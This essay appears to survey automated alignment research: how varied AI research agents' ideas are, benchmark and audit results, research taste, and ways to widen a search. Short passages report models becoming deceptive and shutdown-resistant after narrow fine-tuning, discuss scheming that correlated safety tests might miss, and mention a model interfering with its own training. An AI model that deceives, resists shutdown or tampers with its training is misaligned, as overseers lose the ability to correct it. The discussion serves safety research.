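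On all seven failures, the best AAR method closed more of the gap to a perfect score than the best human idea did, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea. However, the agents had many scored attempts and the researchers had none, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result does show that many attempts can achieve a lot without much variety. The sycophancy team surpassed the best of four human ideas in 7.4 hours, even though 98% of its proposals relied on one training method.

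### Five different seeds on jailbreaks

A separate experiment on jailbreaks did vary the spread of ideas within a team. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams in which each of the five agents started from a different human idea, seven in which all five shared one idea, and seven with no human ideas. Teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally used method families, compared with 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families, for teams with one shared idea.

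That lead disappeared within about 20 methods (four per agent), and all three kinds of team fell to the 0.4 bits mentioned earlier, or about 1.3 families. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest scores, but the differences were not statistically significant.

This is much stronger evidence than the single pair of teams in April, because it compares seven teams of each kind. But it shows only that a brief period of variety did not help, since nobody required a team to keep five directions open for the whole run. The agents may have had good reason to abandon their seeds, as the best human idea for jailbreaks closed about 10% of the gap when tested as written, compared with 67% for the best method in the main AAR run.

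### Did the more varied teams do better?

Chen and colleagues also report that breadth of exploration did not correlate with performance in the ten main runs. On average, the variety of proposals stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while the best score so far kept rising. This is weak evidence, because the best score so far can never fall and would rise during a run whether or not variety was helping.

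The teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, which Chen and colleagues call the exploratory phase. But variety changed little during the runs, so this phase was hardly more exploratory than the rest, and its large gains may not have come from exploration. Many searches make their largest gains early because the first improvements are the easiest to find.

Comparing the teams with one another does not settle the question either. The three teams that kept exploring different mechanisms, on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking, closed 57%, 40% and 96% of the gap. They averaged 64%, against 56% for the other seven, but without reward hacking the exploring teams' average falls to 49%. The failures also differ in difficulty, so a team's score depends heavily on which one it was given.

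In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best acceptable method around the third or fourth day, and 112 further submissions did not improve on it. Either the agents had run out of different ideas or there was little left to find. Chen and colleagues did not measure how varied these submissions were.

### Allowing only surprising ideas

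In another test, Chen and colleagues had a model with web search judge each proposal. The agents could train a method only if the judge gave it more than 60 out of 100 for surprise, meaning that a researcher who knew the literature would not readily have thought of it. They could revise or replace a rejected proposal as often as they liked.

They compared the best methods using benchmark scores and a behavioural audit, in which another model holds conversations designed to provoke the unwanted behaviour.

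| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the best method, without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise of the best method, with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Gap to a perfect score closed, without the filter | 23% | 41% |
| Gap to a perfect score closed, with the filter | 34% | 41% |
| Effect of the filter on the audit result | Worse | Much better |

The filter worked as intended, and requiring surprising ideas did not lower the benchmark score on either failure. The 11-point gain on sycophancy may be luck, though, because it compares one run with another. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' set-up in a different set of sycophancy runs, scores ranged from 17% to 29%. They warn that scores differed even more between repeats of a single set-up than between set-ups.

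In one of those runs, the agents could not see one another's results, and they closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for the original team. Working separately may have hurt them more than any extra independence helped, but this also rests on single runs.

The audits and the benchmarks gave different results. On power seeking, the surprising and ordinary methods had the same benchmark score, but the model trained with the surprising method behaved far more safely in audit conversations of every length tested. On sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no training. A team choosing by benchmark score alone would have had no reason to prefer the safer method for power seeking and would have chosen the worse method for sycophancy.

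Proposals can also be surprising without being varied. The judge compared each proposal with published work, not with the team's other proposals, so all five agents could have pursued the same unusual idea. The test is therefore better evidence about leaving familiar methods than about trying many different ones.

### Variety in machine learning competitions

Evidence from outside alignment covers many more runs. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analysed about 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions. The agents, which used six different models between them, had to build a system for each competition, such as one that detects abusive comments. They won a medal if they did well enough against past human entrants.

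The team at Meta looked at up to the first five ideas an agent had for each competition and noted what type of machine learning model it planned to train. They used entropy to measure how varied those choices were. Runs with more varied choices tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation was 0.72 for average scores and 0.66 for the agents' rank among human entrants.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which introduces an agent that writes research proposals, cites this study as evidence that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance. The correlation supports that claim, but it does not show that variety caused the success. The runs fell into two clusters. Agents using o3 and two other OpenAI models had more varied ideas and won more medals than agents using Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM. A more capable model may draw on more techniques and also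 be better at carrying them out.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with one model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the competitions. The agents' normal instructions encouraged variety, for example by asking for simple ideas first and more advanced ones later. For comparison, the researchers removed this encouragement and told the agents to propose ideas similar to their earlier ones. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search strategy, and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

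About half of that drop came from two competitions, which involved converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches that worked. So variety helped partly because agents that couldn't implement one idea had others to try. That benefit should shrink as agents become better programmers, although Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to become more useful for exploring the possible solutions.

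Another result in the same study suggests that encouraging variety may add little. In a test of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, the team removed the encouragement from the first search strategy but did not ask for similar ideas. The agents won medals in 44% to 46% of attempts at every temperature, about the same as with the encouragement. They clearly did worse when told to repeat themselves, but not when the encouragement was simply removed. The team did not report how varied the ideas were in this test, so they may have stayed fairly varied without prompting.

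### Variety in research problems

Competitions reward good engineering, but alignment research needs more than that. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2025) tested agents on eight problems closer to research, such as protecting private training data or learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. It measured variety by how much an agent's code differed from one attempt to the next.

Greater variety correlated with better results on five of the eight problems. The correlation was strongest, at 0.84, for learning without forgetting. It was slightly negative for privacy and for estimating cause and effect, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

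The agent that explored most broadly, The AI Scientist, had the best result on four problems when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it ran on GPT-5, its code was more varied, but it had the best result on only one problem, where it tied with another agent. Zou and colleagues conclude that variety is not decisive in this comparison and that a model's reasoning and coding ability also matter.

The narrowest agent in the study was Claude Code, which the team had told to refine one line of work step by step. It did poorly on most problems, but it also stopped after an average of about seven of its 100 permitted steps. Stopping so early would limit both the variety of its code and its chances of finding a good method, so its results are weak evidence against a narrow search.

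### Better ideas from a narrower set

A narrow set of ideas can also contain most of the best ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, the study of product ideas mentioned earlier, compared 200 ideas from business students with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. GPT-4 received the same instructions as the students, plus six successful examples for half of its ideas. College-age people then rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

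| | Students | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average likelihood of purchase | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the top 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity within the set | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

GPT-4's ideas were much more alike, but it produced 35 of the 40 best. Its higher average rating can account for much of this. The quality ratings also varied by about the same amount in all three sets, so GPT-4's ideas still differed in quality despite their similar content.

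GPT-4 did not seem to be missing many good products. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. On average, likelihood of purchase was about three percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of distance on the similarity scale. The students produced more of the unusual ideas, but many of these were unpopular. Students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas that were above the middle rating for both novelty and likelihood of purchase.

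These results apply less to alignment than to products, because people can judge from a description whether they want a folding shoe more easily than whether a training method will make a model honest. The GPT-4 version also dates from 2023, and most of the newer models in the study produced more varied ideas. Still, the study shows that a set of ideas may be narrow because it is concentrated on the better ones.

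### Why the results might differ

One possible explanation is the state of the literature. In April, the known methods did poorly even after people had tuned them, so agents had a lot to gain by moving away from them. In August, the most popular method in the literature was sometimes a very good starting point, and in those cases a wider search had less to add.

But even in a field with a large literature, the favourite method can be far from the best possible one. The sycophancy team followed a published technique and closed only about a quarter of the gap. In simulations of biomedical research by Rzhetsky and colleagues, the efficient strategies became bolder as a field matured. It may therefore make sense for agents to start with an established method and for some of them to then try others.

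Another difference between the trials is that the variety persisted in April but not among the jailbreak teams in August. In Zollman's simulations, disagreement helped only when it lasted long enough for a fair test. Four half-hour training runs per agent may not be enough to test an unfamiliar method fairly.

The August trial may have shortened that test by making its agents follow a fixed cycle, while the April agents could spend longer working out why something had failed. The human seeds in August were also much more specific than the directions in April. Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences explain the loss of variety.

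A third difference is what counts as success. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the leaderboards for deception and prompt injection, including the winners. The audit rated bad behaviour from 1 to 10, so lower is better.

| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | Tenth percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
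| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

For both failures, reaching the middle of the leaderboard brought nearly all of the improvement, and moving from there to the top added little or none. There were only four methods per failure, so this may not be a general pattern. If it is, a wider search that raises the top score may not make a model much safer, and a laboratory would lose little by keeping several different methods from the upper half of the leaderboard instead of only the top one.

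Keeping several methods could be worthwhile because good results on one benchmark often fail to transfer to others. Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single prompt injection benchmark, where its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. When applied to two related benchmarks that the team had not worked on, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark and found methods that did well on it but brought almost no average improvement on the others.

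The April results also transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic, the best method from the chat task recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They did not compare how well the two teams' methods transferred, so the advantage of the team with separate directions may be smaller or larger on other tasks.

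Suppose a laboratory has three methods, each with a 50% chance of working on the next model. If they work for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. If all three depend on the same mechanism and fail together, the chance is only 50%. Both AAR trials rated each team mainly by its best method, so neither comparison could detect this advantage of a wider search.

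## Which approaches to alignment might go unexplored?

Even if agents use varied methods, they may work on too narrow a range of problems. In both of Anthropic's trials, people chose problems that a program could score. If developers keep doing this as they hand more of the research to agents, the field may neglect problems that a program can't score.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks to explain why alignment research is hard to hand over to agents. Experts reliably agree on whether somebody has succeeded at a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Reasonable experts may disagree about a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply.

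Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't easily define what makes a picture show a bus, but they can recognise one and correct a model that gets it wrong. The researchers think fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in research on making models more capable. A team can improve a model's coding by training it, testing it and adjusting the training. But the team can't safely test whether a powerful model would turn against its users by giving it the chance, so it has to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal.

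Carlsmith sorts research into three groups by how people evaluate it. Some of the examples in the table come from *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Whether a score improved | Making a model resist jailbreaks; finding a flaw that somebody has planted in a model |
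| Normal science | Whether experiments or proofs support a claim | Explaining how a model computes an answer; testing whether a bad habit spreads from one setting to others |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Working out which threats to prepare for; judging whether a technique will keep working on smarter models |

Carlsmith thinks people have a pretty good record of evaluating normal science, in which he includes mathematics, but a much weaker one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism.

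Automation favours the top row of the table. An agent with a score can discard a bad idea without waiting for a person to read it, and developers can use the same score to train better agents. Scored tasks are also safer to delegate. As frmsaul notes, anyone can check the result of a task whose goal is to raise a number, so a laboratory can give such tasks even to agents it doesn't trust. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly for this reason, citing the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that an agent's errors can pass unnoticed when only a fallible person judges the work. The safest way to use agents today therefore also concentrates their work on what people can already measure.

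A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so agents that work by raising benchmark scores cannot address it. Chen and colleagues accordingly limit their optimism about automation to "well-characterized failures". Important failures can go unnoticed for some time. Researchers have found, for example, that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of antisocial behaviour can also make it deceptive, resistant to shutdown and sympathetic to extremists, though nobody trained it to be any of these. Nobody could build a test for this effect until someone had noticed it. Arb Research, which reviews the whole field each year, describes this line of research as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of exciting work.

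### Where do people work now?

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, roughly maps human effort in the field. The reviewers went through every alignment preprint and every post on the Alignment Forum, then sorted about 800 links by research agenda, spending only about two hours on each agenda. They estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a language model by optimising its outputs. That figure is loose because it includes the teams that prepare commercial models for release, and much of their work would happen without any concern for safety.

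The theoretical agendas look far smaller. The learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems, and its entry names three researchers. Another agenda tries to predict from a network's internal workings when an unusual input will make the network behave in an extreme way, and its entry names five. Nothing suggests that either agenda employs hundreds of people, though these lists are not headcounts.

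Iterative alignment also depends on many assumptions. According to Arb Research, its supporters assume, among other things, that training will not produce hidden optimisers inside a model, that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, and that they learn roughly human concepts. If one of these is false, many methods could fail at once. Nearly all the theoretical agendas on the list are meant for pessimistic or worst cases, in which such assumptions do not hold. Every method the August AARs used adjusted a model through further training, so all their work was within iterative alignment, where plenty of work was already being done.

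Human research is probably more varied than Arb Research's review suggests. Arb tried to include early-stage work that is hard to describe, but admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", the kind somebody can already write a paper about. An agent that learns about alignment from publications has the same limitation, because it can't read ideas that nobody has written up.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the imbalance arises because researchers favor easier problems. His *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024) compares the field to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Researchers who take on the hardest problems tend to make little visible progress, so they leave or switch to something easier. Those who choose easier problems publish, get jobs and attract newcomers. Biologists similarly concentrated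 on genes that were convenient to study.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a similar drift. Around 2018, several researchers proposed ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One was iterated amplification, which would combine many AI imitations of people into a more capable system. But when the researchers turned to engineering, they mostly trained language models on human feedback, which had little connection to the theory.

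The essay also describes two camps of alignment researchers. One wanted to understand intelligence well enough to build a safe AI from scratch, and the other wanted to align ordinary neural networks without such an understanding. Neither paid much attention to a third approach, developing a theory of intelligence and using it to align the neural networks that companies were going to build anyway. The writer now favours this approach, so the example isn't neutral, but it shows how a field can overlook an option because of how people divide up the work.

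Working where progress is easy can still be sensible. Adding another worker to a problem on which nobody can make progress helps little, and results on easy problems sometimes help solve hard ones. Like Wen and colleagues, frmsaul hopes that agents will free people for vaguer work, such as building threat models, designing new measures and interpreting surprising results.

### Is agreement a good sign?

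Wentworth has also given a reason to welcome some convergence. He said on the AXRP podcast that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano started from extremely different directions and all ended up on basically the same problem, the nature of abstraction and the origin of human concepts. In his view, researchers have to work through several layers of the alignment problem before they can see the main obstacles, so people with long experience tend to reach similar views. If so, their agreement would be evidence that the obstacle is real.

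Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence that an agenda is the best one if they chose it independently. Suppose there are ten possible agendas, and each researcher picks the best one 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Two independent researchers both pick the best agenda with probability 0.4², or 16%, and both pick the same worse one with probability 9 × (0.6/9)², or 4%. So when two agree, they are right 80% of the time, and when three agree, they are right 96% of the time. But if copies of one model always make the same choice, a hundred copies are right only 40% of the time, the same as one copy.

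Real cases lie between these extremes. Copies of a model do not always give the same answer, and Wentworth, Garrabrant and Christiano belong to one small research community. But the three had different training and had spent years on different approaches, while copies start with the same knowledge and habits of judgement.

If copies agreed on an agenda, their agreement would be stronger evidence for it if they had started with different ideas and converged because of their own results. Neither AAR trial provides a clear example. The April agents with separate directions did not converge, and the August jailbreak teams that did had been reading a shared leaderboard. Even copies that gathered their evidence separately might all misread it in the same way.

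### Five tests with one blind spot

The same issue arises when a developer has to decide whether a new model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). If the papers were independent, together they would make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, the true risk is much higher than it looks, even if no single paper overstated its own evidence.

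A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw and that each of five safety tests misses it 20% of the time. If the tests err independently, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot that all the tests share. To keep each test's overall miss rate at 20%, each must miss one in nine of the flaws outside the blind spot. The chance that all five miss the flaw is then

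0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵,

or 10.0%, about 300 times as high.

| Number of tests | Chance that all miss the flaw, independent errors | Chance that all miss the flaw, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

Adding more tests of the same kind barely reduces the risk after the second. Adding one test without the blind spot would reduce it from 10% to 2%, even if that test also missed 20% of flaws.

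The developer sees only that the model passed. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of having the flaw before testing, and that a model without the flaw always passes. After five passes, a developer who assumes the tests are independent will estimate a 0.03% chance of a flaw, but the actual chance is 9% because of the blind spot.

Bowkis and colleagues list several ways in which research by agents could come to share errors. The agents may have the same weights and training data, their human reviewers share biases, and the projects may rely on the same methods. Once agents start inventing their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every project that optimises it. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others are not, and a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

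The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every result that depended on this being impossible would fail at the same time. A developer could simplify the links by basing its decision on a few key papers, but if an agent selects those papers, the developer has to trust the agent's judgement.

Human scientists also share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Experiments and a new theory eventually ended that belief, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. A mistaken belief that a powerful model is safe could do great harm before anyone corrected it. The size of the danger depends on how much more correlated agents' errors are than people's, which Bowkis and colleagues don't measure. The 10% in the calculation is only an illustration.

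### Can models choose what to work on?

Better choices about what to study could prevent some of these problems. Zhong and colleagues define research taste as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Steering means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. At first, people would do this and agents would carry out the projects. Later, agents might propose new paradigms while people mainly reviewed the results, as a funding body does with its grants. At that stage, a developer could not assume that its agents would notice if their research was too narrow.

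Baig and colleagues' TASTE benchmark tests one part of this skill, choosing the better of two safety proposals. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

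People found it hard to judge which proposal was better. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence after a discussion. The final benchmark has 92 pairs for which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five, and the 77% estimate for human accuracy applies to these clearer cases. In reply to a reader, Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

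Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the other 18 models' scores could be explained by guessing. Baig and colleagues note that two of the models near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, differences of a few points mean little, but doing well on other tests does not seem to guarantee this skill.

Fable 5 did much worse at comparing proposals that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions warned against this. Their accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points when the question was hidden. Eighteen pairs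 is a small sample, but this bias would be serious in a model that steers research, because the model could underrate proposals that approach a problem in an unexpected way.

In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In another 21% they weighed or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. These differences make it hard to build a benchmark, but they help keep the field broad, since a proposal that one researcher rejects may appeal to another. If every laboratory used the same model to choose projects, this source of variety would disappear, even if the model's judgement were as good as an average researcher's.

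TASTE also covers only part of alignment. The original proposals were all for experimental projects that one or two people could finish in four months. A model could score 100% even if it couldn't recognise a promising theory or tell when a field has too many experiments and too little theory.

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models design experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. For comparison, 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the same coding agent and amount of computing power. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the expert baseline, which was the best human attempt at each task.

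*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy when it compared models' ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Baig and colleagues expect models' taste to improve by default on problems with checkable answers, because companies can cheaply build tests for it. They are unsure how far this improvement will carry over to problems that are hard to check.

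### Could crisp work open up the fuzzy problems?

Carlsmith thinks that progress on experiments can help automate the rest of alignment research. Agents that are good at empirical research could do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating AI research. They could test ways for AI to help people check arguments, study how behaviour learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and improve methods for reading a model's internal workings. Better evaluation could then let people rely on agents for conceptual research too. On this view, people would postpone conceptual problems rather than abandon them. Carlsmith adds that other fields also have difficulty judging AI's work, so companies will have commercial reasons to solve the problem.

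The weak point is the step from easy tasks to hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can judge performance on a task, nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to it. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but this would help only as far as those tests measure honesty. They suggest practising on tasks that experts can judge and other people cannot, or on finished research projects that are too recent for the model to have seen in training. Both would provide known answers, but only for problems that somebody has already solved. Carlsmith also warns that there may not be enough time for the necessary work, in which case the problems left until last would go unstudied.

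Testing many ideas could make up for some lack of research taste, because an agent that can test every idea does not need to know in advance which ones will work. Chen and colleagues found that their agents did as well without human ideas as with them. They suggest that current AARs may not need guidance from experienced researchers, though they tested this only on problems with benchmarks.

Trying many ideas might work for larger projects too. The fellowship proposals behind TASTE allowed for $15,000 of computing power a month over four months. Carrying out all 135 of the machine-written proposals on that budget would cost about $8.1 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The company would then not need to pick the best proposals by reading them. But somebody would still have to decide which of the 135 results mattered, and nobody could tell from the results that a better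 project was missing from the list.

Mathematics provides good evidence that models can go beyond familiar methods. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. Specialists had long tried and failed to prove the conjecture, so a model that could only repeat the most popular methods in the literature is unlikely to have succeeded.

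However, this task was well defined. People had posed the problem more than twenty years earlier and agreed that it was important, and a program could check every step of the proof. The proof is strong evidence that a model can solve a problem in an original way, but it doesn't show that a model would have identified which problem to pose.

Automation changes which parts of alignment are likely to be neglected. Several of the theoretical agendas that Arb Research describes are largely mathematical. One aims to prove that a training process would meet a given specification if it had enough data, time and network capacity. Few people work on such questions, but agents that can prove hard theorems could make rapid progress on them. Proof checkers would let people trust the results. Automation could therefore revive some of the theory that Wentworth thinks the field has avoided.

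People would still have to check that the theorems were about the right things. A proof that a system is honest under some formal definition is useful only if the definition captures what people mean by honesty, and no proof checker can confirm that. The work most at risk of neglect is work with neither a score nor a proof to guide it, such as anticipating failures nobody has seen yet or deciding how much evidence is enough to release a model.

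## What could widen the search?

Most proposals for widening a search change which methods an agent tries on a problem it has been given, while fewer could change which problems anyone works on. The table starts with the wording of a single request and ends with decisions about a whole research programme.

| Proposal | Where people have tried it | What it could widen |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for several answers with probabilities | Creative writing, short questions, a research agent | Methods |
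| Ask for broad directions first, then for ideas in each | Stories, slogans, uses for objects | Methods, or problems if the request is open |
| Keep the best solution of each kind | Robots, mathematics, programming | Methods |
| Reward variety as well as quality in training | Small models that write or suggest hypotheses | Methods, or problems if the request is open |
| Look for ideas that researchers are unlikely to reach | Materials, medicine, machine learning | Both |
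| Spread suggestions across a community | Suggestions for 95 human researchers | Both |
| Mix models from different developers | Groups of AI agents writing proposals | Both |
| Delay the exchange of results | Groups of AI agents, simulated scientists | Methods |
| Reserve computing power for unpopular directions | Mathematical models of human science | Both |
| Fund research partly by lottery | Human funding bodies | Both |
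| Have people set the agenda | Both AAR trials | Mainly problems |

### Asking for more than one answer

The easiest change is to reword the request. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, the user asks for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In a stricter version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10. The reasoning is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke about coffee therefore produces a familiar joke, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities produces a range of jokes, which should be closer to the variety in the model's original training text.

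Answers in creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Some of this gain came from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list and 3.01 when it added probabilities to the list. For stories, the list barely changed the rating, from 2.74 to 2.76, but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

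The basic version lowered quality somewhat, but larger models lost less quality and gained more variety. To check whether the variety was useful, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 machine-written mathematics problems and tested them on three benchmarks. The models averaged 30.6% when the problems came from single requests, 34.3% when they came from lists and 36.1% when they came from verbalized sampling.

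Other researchers had less success with verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with simply asking for all the answers, using simple questions that have many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 77.6%. The gap was only about three percentage points for a small Llama model.

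*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that uses verbalized sampling to plan machine learning experiments. On one task, after a neural network had done well, the agent listed three next steps: combining that network with fuller coverage of the data, trying a larger network, and adjusting the training for rare categories. It gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system drew one at random.

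The AARs in the August trial could easily work this way instead of always writing up their top-ranked candidate. If five agents drew at random with the probabilities above, all five would pick the same option only 3% of the time, and at least one would try the least favoured option 67% of the time. But the three steps in the example are all routine, and a random draw cannot pick an approach the agent never listed.

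In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) first ask the model for five broad directions, then make 30 separate requests for an idea in each. Each request for an idea can also tell the model to make it stand out from others it might give for the same task. The table shows how much each change increased the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between 150 ideas.

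| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stand out | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Five directions and the instruction | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The instruction alone used about 10% more text than ordinary requests. With GPT-5.4, the two changes together used 61% more. Showing GPT-5.4 earlier ideas and asking for something different produced about as much variety, but used 3.7 times as much text as ordinary requests. Quality stayed about the same or improved, but was measured only by automatic scores.

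Ibrahim and colleagues tested stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects, where a model probably knows most of the broad directions. A model may know fewer of them in alignment research, and copies of one model would probably list mostly the same five directions. In the April AAR trial, Claude's pool of ideas stayed skewed even after extra rounds of sampling and debate.

Demanding variety can also make each attempt worse. In *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026), a model had to help find the right entry for a piece of data in a large classification scheme. Four ordinary guesses together found the entry 73.5% of the time, compared with 66.4% for four guesses from a prompt that demanded variety. The guesses from that prompt overlapped less, but each was less accurate. Variety is worth more when several methods might work than when there is one right entry,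 but an agent that avoids its best idea in order to be different still risks making worse attempts.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms look for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced a widely used example, MAP-Elites, in 2015. The user chooses a few features on which solutions can differ and divides them into a grid. The algorithm tests some starting solutions and puts each into the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, alters the solution in it and tests the result. The altered solution goes into the cell that matches its own features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

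Suppose a team of agents is trying to reduce sycophancy, and its grid sorts methods by how they train the model and where the training signal comes from. The numbers, which are invented, show what share of the gap to a perfect score each method closes.

| Source of the training signal | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 5% | 8% | empty |
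| The model's own answers | 12% | empty | 26% |
| The model's internal activity | empty | 3% | empty |

An agent now tests another version of self-distillation on the model's own answers, which closes 24% of the gap. The algorithm discards it because its cell already holds a method at 26%. A second agent tries preference optimisation on the model's own answers and closes only 10%, but the algorithm keeps this method because its cell was empty. Later the algorithm picks the same method at random, and an agent improves it to 31%, the best result so far. A search that kept only its three best methods would have kept those at 26%, 24% and 12% and dropped the 10% method before any agent could improve it.

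The drawback is that most trials start from weaker methods. With six filled cells, only one trial in six builds on the best method, and if that method is already close to the best possible, the other five are mostly wasted.

Keeping second-best solutions also provides backups if the best one fails. In a 2015 *Nature* paper, Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to map about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried gaits from the map and, in less than two minutes, found one that worked. If a laboratory's favourite alignment method stopped working on a new model, the laboratory could try others from its grid in the same way.

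FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, keeps variety by separating populations instead. A language model rewrites short programs, and an evaluator runs and scores them. The programs are kept in separate groups called islands, and each prompt includes programs from only one island. At intervals, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. An island that starts weakly therefore has some time to improve before it can be cleared. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line; the largest previously known set had 496.

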